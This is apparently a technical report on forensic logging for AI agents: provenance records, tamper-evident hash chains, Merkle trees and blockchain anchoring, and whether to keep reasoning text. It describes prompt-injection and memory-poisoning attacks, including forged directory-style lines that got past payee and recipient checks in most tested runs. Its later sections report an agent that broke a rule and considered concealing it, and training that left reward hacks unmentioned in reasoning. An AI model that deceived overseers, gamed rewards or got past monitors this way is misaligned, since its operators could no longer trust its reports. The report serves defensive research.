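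The researchers used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests. In the banking runs, their check flagged a transfer if the payee had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. They then added one line with the attacker's account to each of the 403 flagged runs. When the line was formatted like a directory entry, the check accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of those runs. A similar line got past a check on email recipients in 99% of 203 flagged runs. An ordinary sentence with the same account or address never got past either check, so the result depended on the line's format.

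Accepting a name only when it came from a lookup the agent had actually made reduced both figures to zero, and the checks caught as many attacks and raised as many false alarms as before. The harness can apply this rule because it makes the calls itself and can match each result to its call. Requiring only that the name come from a tool result doesn't help, because a planted line can look like a tool result too.

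Kekatos and colleagues also found that the simple and improved checks gave identical results when nobody had planted a line. A firm that tested its log only on ordinary traffic could not tell which check it was using.

The fix doesn't stop an attacker who has compromised the source. In the supplier example, the harness would correctly label the false account number as text from the supplier's real website, obtained through a real browser call. The firm therefore also needs a rule that text from a website can't authorise a change of bank details, which software can enforce using the label.

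Some checks still need a model, because a summary may reword the clerk's rule, and software that compares text can't tell whether the new wording means the same thing. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the clerk's rules from her own messages before the agent reads anything untrusted, so that a web page can't alter the list. A model then compares the summary with the list, and the harness logs the model's prompt and answer for an auditor to review.

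### The test on 240 runs

For their test, Shah and Kathrotia built the design as a layer of Python code. The 120 harmless runs included events that could look suspicious, such as sensitive actions that a user had approved. The 120 runs with planted faults fell into six groups of 20:

- injected text with a forged source
- a summary that drops a user's rule
- a memory that gains authority
- an approval that the agent uses again after a rollback
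- a rollback that leaves the old cache in place
- a second agent that exceeds its permissions or passes on untrusted text

They compared their records with a log of tool calls and with traces in OpenTelemetry's format. The table's last column gives the share of faulty runs in which they could identify the exact step where the fault began.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected (recall) | Harmless runs flagged (false-positive rate) | Exact step found |
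|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full design, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full design | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Full design, without lineage | – | – | 48.3% |
| Full design, without approval and cache details | – | – | 65.0% |
| Full design, without summary comparisons | – | – | 83.3% |

The OpenTelemetry traces did badly on harmless runs because they had no lasting record of approvals, so the checks flagged many sensitive actions that a user had allowed.

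OpenTelemetry's conventions are also changing quickly. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has standard names for operations such as calling a model, running a tool and retrieving data, but none for compaction, consolidation or rollback. Its status is "Development", so the fields may still change. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, reports that a recent version added a record type for retrieval. Documentation from Latitude, which sells a tracing service, lists newer operations for creating, updating, deleting and searching memories. A firm that used these operations could see that the agent saved a note on Monday and read it on Thursday, but it would still need to add the trust label and the link to the web page.

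Logging retrieval separately matters because the harness often loads memories without any tool call. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) compared this arrangement with retrieval by tool call on one model. The log showed the retrieval in all 80 successful attacks when the agent had to fetch the poisoned memory with a tool, but in none of 141 when the harness supplied it. Even a visible retrieval is weak evidence of an attack, since agents often consult their memory before sending a legitimate email. In tests on 13 models, Leong found this pattern in 25–58% of harmless sessions.

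Shah and Kathrotia weakened their test by choosing faults that their own records were built to expose. If we convert their percentages to runs, the full design found the exact step in 118 of the 120 faulty runs. Without lineage it lost 60 of these, without the approval and cache details 40, and without the summary comparisons 18. These losses add up to exactly 118, as we'd expect if three of the six groups of faults depended only on lineage, two only on the approval and cache details, and one only on the summary comparisons, with both missed runs in that last group.

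If so, the drop to 48.3% confirms that lineage works as intended, but the size of the drop mostly depends on how many lineage faults the test included. With five groups of these faults instead of three, the figure would have fallen to about 15%. Real incidents may have quite a different mix of faults, some of which may not match any field in the design.

The absence of false alarms in 120 harmless runs is also limited evidence, because a system with a true false-alarm rate of 2.5% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing none. At a company like the one in the Copilot example, where only one item in 10,000 contains an attack, that rate would produce about 250 false alarms for every real attack. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the design still needs testing on live work.

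Ordinary logs can also do much better than the table suggests if they include the user's request, the tools' results and the agent's reasoning. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used logs of this kind, mixing records of successful attacks with 1,800 normal requests and 9,000 normal tool calls. Starting from one suspicious action, its software used the agent's written reasoning to infer which result had led to which later call. It found the call that brought in the malicious text in 94% of cases. But it searches only the log between the suspicious action and the user request just before it, so in the supplier case it would examine Thursday's session and not Monday's visit to the website.

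That isn't directly comparable with 98.3%, because AgentTracer looks for only one kind of fault and someone has to spot the suspicious action first. But it suggests that a firm with full transcripts could reconstruct many of the links within a session afterwards. Unlike recorded lineage, this reconstruction depends on the agent's reasoning accurately reflecting why it acted.

### The cost of the records

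The records take little time to write and little space to store. For seven of the eight transfers, writing a record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds (millionths of a second). The eighth, compaction, took 81.6 microseconds because the harness has to compare identifiers before and after the summary. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte.

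These figures leave out the parts that use the most storage and time. The records contain fingerprints and pointers, while the full text takes up additional space in its own store. Any check that needs a model adds a model call, which is far slower than writing a record. Even an ordinary content scanner that Shah and Kathrotia cite adds about 8 milliseconds per tool call, several hundred times as long as it takes to write most of the records.

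Screenshots take much more storage. An agent that operates a website or desktop program may see its instructions only as an image, and the harness can't fetch that screen again once it has changed. Keeping a full screenshot for each of a thousand transfers takes hundreds of megabytes or gigabytes. For a million runs a day, that comes to hundreds of terabytes or more. A firm can save space by keeping only part of each image, or only what changed since the last one. But if it crops the image around the button the agent clicked, it may cut out the pop-up with the attacker's text.

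### Unlogged channels and flooding

Shah and Kathrotia leave two attacks unsolved. In one, an attacker can steer the agent onto a channel that the harness doesn't log. Suppose the supplier's page gets the agent to run a small script that downloads further instructions and carries them out. The harness records the command that started the script, but the downloaded instructions never pass through the harness. They get no identifier or label, so the lineage stops at the command.

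An attacker can also flood the harness with events, for example by getting the agent to make thousands of pointless calls. If records arrive faster than the harness can store them, the temporary buffer may overflow and lose the one that matters. A firm could make the agent wait until each record is stored, but then an attacker can halt the agent by flooding the log.

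## Agent Flight Recorder: how a log is made tamper-evident

An investigator can use Shah and Kathrotia's records to trace a changed bank account back to a web page, but only if nobody has rewritten the records, and their design relies on the operator not to do so. In September 2026, Bindschaedler and colleagues published the Agent Flight Recorder, a design for disputes in which the operator may have something to hide. It uses standard cryptography, some of which dates from the 1990s.

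### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash or fingerprint. The Flight Recorder uses SHA-256, which always produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

That isn't true of every hash function. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030* reports that the US standards institute is retiring SHA-1, an older function, because computers can now create fraudulent messages that share a hash with the original. If a log used SHA-1, an attacker could prepare two invoices with the same hash, one with hidden instructions and one without, and later swap one for the other.

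Here is a hash chain of four records from the invoice case, each with the fingerprint of the one before it. The four-character fingerprints are made up, since real ones are much longer.

| Record | Content | Fingerprint of previous record | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the invoice | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | The agent opens the payroll folder | 3fa1 | 9c07 |
| 3 | The agent emails files to the attacker's address | 9c07 | b52e |
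| 4 | The agent enters the invoice in the ledger | b52e | 71d8 |

Suppose someone at the firm changes the address in record 3 to that of the firm's accountant. The fingerprint of record 3 is now e04c, but record 4 still contains b52e. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

The culprit can fix this by writing e04c into record 4. That changes the fingerprint of record 4 from 71d8 to, say, 2a96, and the chain is consistent again. In a longer log the culprit has to recompute every later record, but this is quick. The Flight Recorder's prototype takes about 48 microseconds to write an event, so rebuilding a log of 100,000 events at that speed would take about five seconds. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls and keeps a hash chain of its decisions. The paper acknowledges that someone with enough privileges can rewrite the system's whole table,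 and that only a fingerprint stored elsewhere would reveal it.

Only someone who had noted the old final fingerprint, 71d8, could tell that the four records had changed. They would also notice a change to record 4, which can't be detected from the chain alone because no later record contains record 4's fingerprint.

### Keys that change after every record

One way to stop an intruder from rebuilding the chain is to make the calculation depend on a secret. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), use a secret key that changes after every record. In simplified form, the method works like this:

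1. The machine that keeps the log shares a starting key, A₁, with a trusted computer somewhere else.
2. When the machine writes record j, it uses the current key Aⱼ to compute an authentication code for the latest fingerprint in the chain. Nobody can compute the right code without the key.
3. The machine computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), where H is the hash function, and permanently deletes Aⱼ.

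An intruder who takes over the machine after record 3 finds only A₄. Hashes can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover A₃ or produce a valid code for an altered record 3. The trusted computer still has A₁, from which it can derive every key and check every code. The one small gap is that record 3 has no protection if the intruder arrives after the machine writes it but before the machine replaces the key.

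The intruder can still delete records, but the trusted computer will detect the deletion when it next checks the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion. Preventing it requires a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked hackers, attached a printer to a networked computer for this reason.

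Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this protection of earlier records forward integrity. It depends on the machine following the scheme until the break-in. A firm could keep a copy of A₁ and use it to rewrite its own log. The trusted computer could also forge records, because the same key creates and checks the codes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore assumes that whoever keeps the log is never trustworthy, and relies on outside auditors who hold fingerprints of it. The Flight Recorder also relies on fingerprints held outside, and doesn't use changing authentication keys.

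### Merkle trees and epochs

To check one record in a plain hash chain against a fingerprint kept outside the log, an auditor needs every record from that one to the latest. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving that a log of 80 million events contains a particular event might take 800 megabytes of data with a chain. Their method, which uses a Merkle tree, needs 3 kilobytes. The tree combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left.

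With eight records, the tree starts from their eight fingerprints, H₁ to H₈. The software computes H₁₂ = H(H₁ ‖ H₂), where ‖ means joining two strings end to end, and computes H₃₄, H₅₆ and H₇₈ the same way. It then combines these four into H₁₂₃₄ and H₅₆₇₈, and those two into a single fingerprint called the root, M. Changing any record changes every fingerprint above it, including the root.

Suppose the firm wants to prove to its insurer that record 3 belongs to a log whose root the insurer already holds. It sends record 3 and three fingerprints: H₄, H₁₂ and H₅₆₇₈. The insurer then computes:

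1. H₃ from the record
2. H₃₄ = H(H₃ ‖ H₄)
3. H₁₂₃₄ = H(H₁₂ ‖ H₃₄)
4. M = H(H₁₂₃₄ ‖ H₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the root, record 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it since the insurer received the root. The insurer doesn't see the other seven records. Doubling the number of records adds only one fingerprint to the proof.

The Flight Recorder collects events into groups called epochs, with 100 events each in most of the tests, and builds a Merkle tree for each epoch. A proof for one event then takes seven fingerprints, or 224 bytes. To link the epochs, the recorder combines each tree's root with the result for the previous epoch:

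R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

Here M_t is the Merkle root of epoch t, and R_t is the "epoch root" that the recorder deposits with an outside party, a step called anchoring. For the first epoch, 32 zero bytes replace the missing R_{t−1}. If the operator later deletes all of epoch 5, epoch 6 still points to R₅, and the operator has no records that would produce it.

### What each event contains

Each event in the Flight Recorder has eight fields. This is how they might look for the email in the invoice case:

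| Field | What it holds | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Send the payroll files to the attacker's address |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks that ran, their verdicts and the policy version | The rule for outgoing mail, which allowed it |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the prompt they saw | The clerk, and the wording of the request |
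| Execution | The exact command or call that ran | The message that the harness passed to the mail server |
| Effects | The result, the change or the error | Confirmation that the server accepted the message |
| Context provenance | The sources retrieved, with their fingerprints; earlier tool results; whether the system was live or a test | The fingerprint of the invoice text, on the live system |
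| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent's software, tools and add-ons | The versions in use on Monday |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that asked for the action, its own record of the request, and the authority it passed on | Empty, since only one agent was involved |

The log records intent and execution separately because software between the model and the tool may change the call. If the model proposed one address and the mail server received another, the investigator should look for the fault in the harness or the tool. The intent field deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning.

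Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval field contain the approver's digital signature for that specific action. If the field contained only a name, an operator could record an approval that a clerk never gave.

The format of a record matters because its hash depends on every byte. Two programs can write the same record in JSON, a common text format, with the fields in a different order. The copies would mean the same thing but have different hashes, so an unaltered copy could look like a forgery. The Flight Recorder avoids this by using deterministic CBOR, a compact format with fixed rules for ordering fields and writing numbers.

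Like Shah and Kathrotia's design, Agent Flight Recorder keeps the full content in a separate store, which it usually encrypts. The chain and the trees use only a short record with the content's fingerprint and some basic details. If the firm loses the store, the fingerprints still prove that a record existed, but nobody can recover the attacker's text from them.

### Where to lodge the fingerprint

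An operator can store a log's fingerprints in several places, which differ mainly in whom an outsider must then trust. Most of this table follows the comparison by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

| Place | Whom an outsider must trust | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever runs the storage | People with access to it |
| A signed digest (a fingerprint with the operator's digital signature) | The holder of the signing key | Anyone with the matching public key |
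| A timestamping authority | The authority | Anyone who accepts its certificate |
| A transparency log | The log's operator, unless auditors check it | Anyone with the proof |
| A public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not reverse its history | Anyone with the proof |

Write-once storage is enough for a firm that only wants to investigate its own staff or an intruder. It gives an outsider little assurance if the firm controls the storage, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs that operators run themselves. Signed digests have a similar weakness, because whoever holds the key can sign a replacement. Amazon's CloudTrail, a log of activity in its cloud, protects its files with signed digests. This works well for disputes that don't involve Amazon, which holds the key.

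A timestamping authority receives only a fingerprint and returns a signed statement that the fingerprint existed at a certain time. *NovaFabric* (2026), another recorder for agents, combines such timestamps with a Merkle log for each customer and doesn't use a blockchain. A timestamp makes it hard to backdate a forgery, but it doesn't show that the log has only one version. If the firm discovered the leak on Monday afternoon, it could write a second version of the log that evening, get timestamps for both, and decide later which one to show.

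Bindschaedler and colleagues call this equivocation, or a fork, in which two histories share a beginning and then diverge. The firm might show its insurer a log in which the clerk approved the email, and show the employees' lawyers one in which nobody did. Both logs would have valid hash chains.

### Certificate Transparency as a model

The web already has a large system for catching this kind of cheating, called Certificate Transparency. Browsers recognise a genuine website by its certificate, issued by a company called a certificate authority. If an authority makes a mistake or someone breaks into it, an impostor may get a certificate for someone else's site. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public Merkle logs so that site owners and others can look for wrongly issued ones. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to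 including the certificate. IETF's *RFC 9162*, the specification for version 2.0, says that anyone with such a timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log. Failure to provide that proof is evidence of misbehaviour.

To catch a fork, auditors also have to compare the roots they received. Crosby and Wallach describe how the keeper of a log can prove that a newer root extends an older one. In the eight-record example, suppose the insurer received the root H₁₂₃₄ when the log had only four records. The employees' lawyers later receive M, the root for all eight. The firm sends them H₅₆₇₈, and they check that H₁₂₃₄ and H₅₆₇₈ together produce M. If the insurer saw a different version of the first four records, the firm can't provide a valid proof.

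This works only if the insurer and the lawyers exchange roots, or if the firm has to publish every root where both can see it. Crosby and Wallach say that a log isn't tamper-evident at all if its keeper knows that nobody will audit it.

The main difficulty in copying Certificate Transparency for agents is finding someone to inspect the records. Certificates are public, and site owners have good reason to look for false ones issued in their names. An agent's records are mostly private, so an outsider could check that there is one consistent history but not whether its contents look suspicious. Insurers, regulators or large customers would probably have to do that. Relying on a few checkers need not rule out the approach, since Google, in its paper on Trillian, its software for running such logs, also expects a small number of dedicated auditors to do the checks that require downloading the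 whole log. Bindschaedler and colleagues list a shared transparency log for agents from different vendors as future work.

### For and against a blockchain

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep, so that no single company can rewrite it. The Flight Recorder sends each epoch root, but no text from the log, to a small program on the blockchain. The program stores the root with the epoch number, the time, the sender's identity and a pointer to the previous root.

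The best argument for publishing the log's roots on a public blockchain is that the parties don't need to have agreed on a neutral third party beforehand. Suppose a firm's agent asks a supplier's agent to change a delivery, the change causes a loss, and each company blames the other. Neither will accept the other's server as neutral, and they may never have agreed on a timestamping authority. A court could check either company's records against the published roots, even if that company had gone out of business, as long as someone still had the records.

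But the companies still have to arrange some things in advance. A court has to know which program and which sender's identity belong to a company, and the design relies on the company to publish this separately, for example in a signed statement. A company that hadn't published it could run two recorders under two identities and later present the more convenient one. If two roots claim the same epoch under one identity, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour, but this rule doesn't cover a second identity that nobody knows about. The court also needs the records themselves, and the blockchain can't force the company to hand them over.

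Many of the cheaper blockchains rely on one operator to put transactions in order. An outage at that operator delays new roots but doesn't affect earlier ones. The firm can also delay its roots on purpose to gain time to edit the log, so somebody has to check that they arrive regularly.

Companies that already deal with each other also have a cheaper option. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly store fingerprints of one another's logs. If the firm's and the supplier's recorders exchanged signed fingerprints this way, neither company could rewrite its log without contradicting a fingerprint the other holds. The Flight Recorder's delegation field already does part of this, since it contains the fingerprint of the other agent's request.

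Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping authority or a transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on an auditor. For the firm in the invoice case, whose likely opponents are its own employees and its insurer, it would probably be enough to timestamp the log regularly and give the insurer a copy of each root. A blockchain makes more sense between companies that have not agreed on an auditor.

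Any anchor that relies on digital signatures may also become less secure over time. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* says that from 15 March 2027 the browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common type of signature. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing* reports that US agencies want faster upgrades because of AI discoveries about encryption, though they see no immediate and widespread threat. Anyone who could forge a timestamping authority's signature could backdate a rewritten log. A firm that keeps logs for years should therefore get new timestamps for its old fingerprints before the signature method fails. This problem doesn't affect a root if several outsiders have stored their own copies of it.

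### The tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues built a prototype in about 1,500 lines of Python and tested it on artificial logs of up to 10,000 events. They started with a plain log and added one layer at a time. To test tamper detection, they changed a log at ten positions, eight spread through the middle and two at the end.

| Log | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
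|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With the eight fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of the versions raised a false alarm. The 48 microseconds and 512 bytes are totals for the full system, though the paper describes them as added overhead. Compared with the plain log, the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event, which hardly matters next to a tool call. About one event in a hundred takes much longer, roughly 30 milliseconds, because the recorder has to prepare and sign the message to the blockchain. A finished product could do that in the background.

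The hash chain detected 90% of the tampering because one of the ten positions tested was the final event, the only position where it missed changes. With positions chosen at random in a log of 10,000 events, it would have missed about one change in 10,000. Changes to the final event still matter, because the newest event is often the one someone wants to hide.

A bigger problem is that the tests seem to have edited and deleted events without recomputing the later hashes. If they had recomputed them, the bare chain would have detected nothing, rather than 90% of the tampering. The Merkle layer's 100% has the same weakness. The tree reveals a change to the last event only if the tamperer can't also replace the stored root, and an operator who controls the machine can replace it.

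The fork test is therefore the most informative. The researchers recorded an original log and anchored it, then recorded a different continuation with a second recorder and compared its roots with the anchored ones. This is much like an operator rewriting a log from some point onwards and destroying the original. All ten forks were detectable with anchoring and none without it. This result follows from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the code works. It also shows that, in this design, only the anchor protects an outsider against a competent operator.

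### The cost of anchoring

The researchers sent 100 roots to a test version of a blockchain and measured how much computation each one needed. From this, they estimated that sending one root costs about $0.0023 on a network that runs on top of Ethereum and about $6.89 on Ethereum itself, assuming typical fees and an Ether price of $2,500.

| Events per epoch | Time between roots, at one event a second | Cost per 100,000 events, cheaper network | Cost per 100,000 events, Ethereum |
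|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

Anyone who controls the machine can rewrite events until their root is anchored. Agents rarely produce an event every second, so this can take a long time. If Monday's invoice job took only 20 steps and the agent then sat idle, an epoch of 100 events wouldn't close that day, and all 20 steps could still be rewritten. A firm should therefore also close epochs at fixed time intervals. At the estimated price, one root a minute would cost about $1,200 a year for each recorder, and one an hour about $20.

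The paper did not compare the blockchain version with timestamps, signed digests or any other kind of anchor. It correctly describes the blockchain version as the only one it tested that allows neutral verification, but that version was also the only one with any outside witness.

### Searching the log

The researchers also planted failures in artificial logs, searched for the relevant events, and measured precision, the share of results that were relevant. In a prompt-injection scenario, they looked for the check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was right (a precision of 0.013). A search of the policy field returned only the right event (a precision of 1.0). When they asked whether another agent had requested the action, the text search returned 13 events, of which one was right (a precision of 0.077).

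These improvements come from the structured fields, not the cryptography, because they appear once the eight fields are added, before the hash chain is. An ordinary database with the same fields would presumably perform as well. The text search was also a weak baseline. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that they compared their system with plain logging rather than a mature audit product, and that they wrote both the failures and the questions themselves. Their only real data came from five runs of a coding agent, totaling 38 events, which they used just to measure speed.

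### Events after a break-in

Schneier and Kelsey described a limit that still applies to every design of this kind. Once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log, the attacker can write anything to it, and the new entries will have valid hashes. Anchoring those entries only proves when they were written.

In the invoice case, the attacker never reaches the recorder, so the entries about the payroll folder and the email remain trustworthy. The limit applies if injected text makes an agent with command-line access take over the machine that holds the recorder.

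In that case the most valuable entry, the one containing the malicious text just before the takeover, may also be the least protected. The agent might read a web page at event 41 and give the attacker control of the machine at event 44, while the epoch closes at event 100. The attacker then has time to remove the page from the log before the recorder sends the root. Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys would work better here, because they protect each entry as soon as the machine deletes the old key.

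A simpler solution is to send every entry to another machine immediately. Schneier and Kelsey say their method is unnecessary when a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine is always available. That condition was hard to meet in 1998, but most agents today depend on a constant connection anyway. The agent's account must not be able to reach the other machine, and an outsider should still hold the roots if the operator might cheat.

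### Missing events and attested hardware

None of these methods can ensure that an event is logged. The links between epochs reveal a missing epoch but not an event left out before the epoch closed, so an intact chain wouldn't have revealed the events missing from Copilot's log.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway, the software that passes on the agent's tool calls, in a trusted execution environment. This is a protected part of a processor that can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running. An auditor could compare the attestation with a published version of the program, so the operator couldn't secretly replace the gateway with a version that dropped inconvenient events. The researchers haven't built this yet.

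Attestation would help most against an operator who tampers with the gateway, and less against an agent that has another route to the outside world. If the agent's machine can open its own internet connections, even an attested gateway will record only the traffic that passes through it. The firm would have to block the other routes and keep the passwords for the mailbox and the file server where only the gateway can use them. aiAuthZ uses a similar arrangement, in which the software running the agent holds no keys.

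Crosby and Wallach note that the security of such systems also depends on protecting the hardware from someone with complete physical access. An operator with its own servers has that access. If it extracted the key that signs the attestations, it could sign attestations for any program.

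## Recording an agent's reasoning, refusals and escalations

An agent usually writes out its reasoning before it opens a folder or sends an email, and a firm has to decide whether to keep that text. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave it out of the Flight Recorder, while Pustozerova and colleagues want all of it saved. The choice matters most when an agent resists an attack, because its reasoning may be the only place it mentioned the attack.

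### The case for leaving reasoning out

Bindschaedler and colleagues object to logging reasoning text because it varies between providers and model versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be something a provider's contract forbids customers to log. They designed their log for disputes between companies, so its fields need to mean the same thing whichever model the agent uses. Tool names and email addresses meet that requirement, but reasoning text may be pages of rough working from one model and a one-line summary from another. Some summaries may also be too vague to help an investigator. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that AI Studio had replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning with phrases such as "I am completing this task".

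The privacy objection is serious. The Flight Recorder can encrypt each event under its own key, so a firm can show an auditor three events out of a thousand and keep the rest closed. But the agent's reasoning before it enters an invoice may mention anything it has read that morning, including salaries or an employee's illness. If the firm stored that reasoning with the invoice event, the auditor would see it too.

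### The case for saving it

Harmless-looking text can lead a model step by step to a harmful conclusion. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that saved reasoning can help investigators expose these attacks.

An agent's reasoning can also reveal what its answer hides. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the model recognised a clear rule and a way to comply with it, but it broke the rule and considered how to conceal this. Its answer to the user didn't mention the violation. No attacker was involved, but someone investigating an attack would want the same kind of evidence. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a model can be far better at catching another model cheating on coding tasks when it reads that model's reasoning than when it sees only actions and outputs.

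A firm that discards an agent's reasoning can't get it back, because running the model again produces different text and the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Pustozerova and colleagues consider the agent's input even more important than its reasoning, and the Flight Recorder keeps fingerprints of the sources the agent retrieved. Pustozerova and colleagues also distinguish the evidence a firm keeps from the part it discloses, which answers much of the privacy objection. A firm could keep the reasoning in an encrypted store, as the Flight Recorder does with its other content, and open it only for serious incidents.

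The reasoning would need its own keys, because the Flight Recorder derives each event's key from one key per epoch, and a court that obtained an epoch's key could read every event in it. A contractual ban on logging is harder to get around, but the firm can at least record that the provider withheld the text, so nobody later mistakes the gap for a deletion.

### Reasoning text does influence actions

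Whether an agent's written reasoning is worth storing depends on how much it reveals about why the agent acted. The reasoning can cause an action and still omit what led the agent to reason that way. In the invoice case, the agent might write "the payroll files are needed for reconciliation" and send them for that reason, without mentioning that the idea came from the PDF.

There is good evidence that an agent's written reasoning can determine its actions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small models on pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. In one test, the history also announced a change in the lock, so the agent had to work out whether the file was currently locked. Each model acted without reasoning, with its own reasoning, or with the reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair. The table gives the number of pairs in which the agent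 moved the file.

| Reasoning before the action | Qwen3-8B, file locked | Qwen3-8B, file unlocked | Qwen3.5-9B, file locked | Qwen3.5-9B, file unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 | 98 | 13 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 | 7 | 12 |
| Written for the other version | 39 | 4 | 12 | 7 |

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B mostly moved the file when it was unlocked. The swapped reasoning reversed this almost exactly, although the history still contained the correct information. The effect on Qwen3.5-9B was much weaker. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a similar result from simple grid worlds, where agents' actions followed reasoning that the researchers had copied from other decisions.

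This may not hold for an action as simple as forwarding a folder. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the causal role of reasoning depends on how hard the task is. A current model hardly needs to think to attach files to an email, so it might have sent them regardless of the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

### It often leaves out the source

Researchers usually test whether reasoning is complete by planting a hint and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

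Contradictions between a model's answers can expose misleading reasoning without a planted hint. A model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is larger than Y and when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a plausible argument each time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found rates of after-the-fact justification ranging from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning turned on. All the models it tested are now old. The low rates also should not reassure an investigator much, because a prompt-injected agent can omit the source of an idea without contradicting itself.

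Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the invoice case in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with a cue about the user's preferences. The cue appeared, with identical wording, in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary ("explicit") or raw material such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference ("implicit"). There were 5,000 samples with a cue and 100 without.

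The researchers then counted how often the answer followed the preference (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often the reasoning behind those answers recorded a decision to tailor the answer (the verbalised commitment rate, VCR). The share of cases in which the cue won but the reasoning didn't record the decision is

unverbalised adoption = CFR × (1 − VCR).

If answers followed the cue in half of the cases and the reasoning recorded this in 80% of those, answers would follow the cue without the reasoning recording it in 10% of all cases (0.5 × 0.2).

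All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool. The difference in VCR ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Implicit cues also made recording the decision less likely. An indirect prompt injection arrives through a tool, so reasoning text may be least complete in the cases an investigator cares about.

Instructions didn't reliably fix this. A prompt that asked models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of the 15 models. On Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less complete for cues in the user's message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 0.07.

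Gema and colleagues also had two other models read the transcripts and look for answers that followed the preference. When the cue came from a tool, adding the reasoning did not detectably help GPT-5.6-Luna, though it did help the much older GPT-4o-mini. This weakens the case for storing reasoning, at least for subtle influences. But the cues were preferences rather than commands. An agent that obeys an instruction to email a folder has to choose files and an address, and it may well write about those choices in its reasoning. The researchers also wrote the tool call into each transcript themselves, so the models being tested never chose to fetch the cue.

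### How training can remove the evidence

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less informative by training on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run wasn't part of Argon or any other production model.

Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task properly. During the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features associated with hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

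These figures measure different things, and the 61% is not the fall in openly discussed hacks. If the number of hacks itself rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone relying on a keyword search of the reasoning would have seen a large apparent improvement while the model was cheating more.

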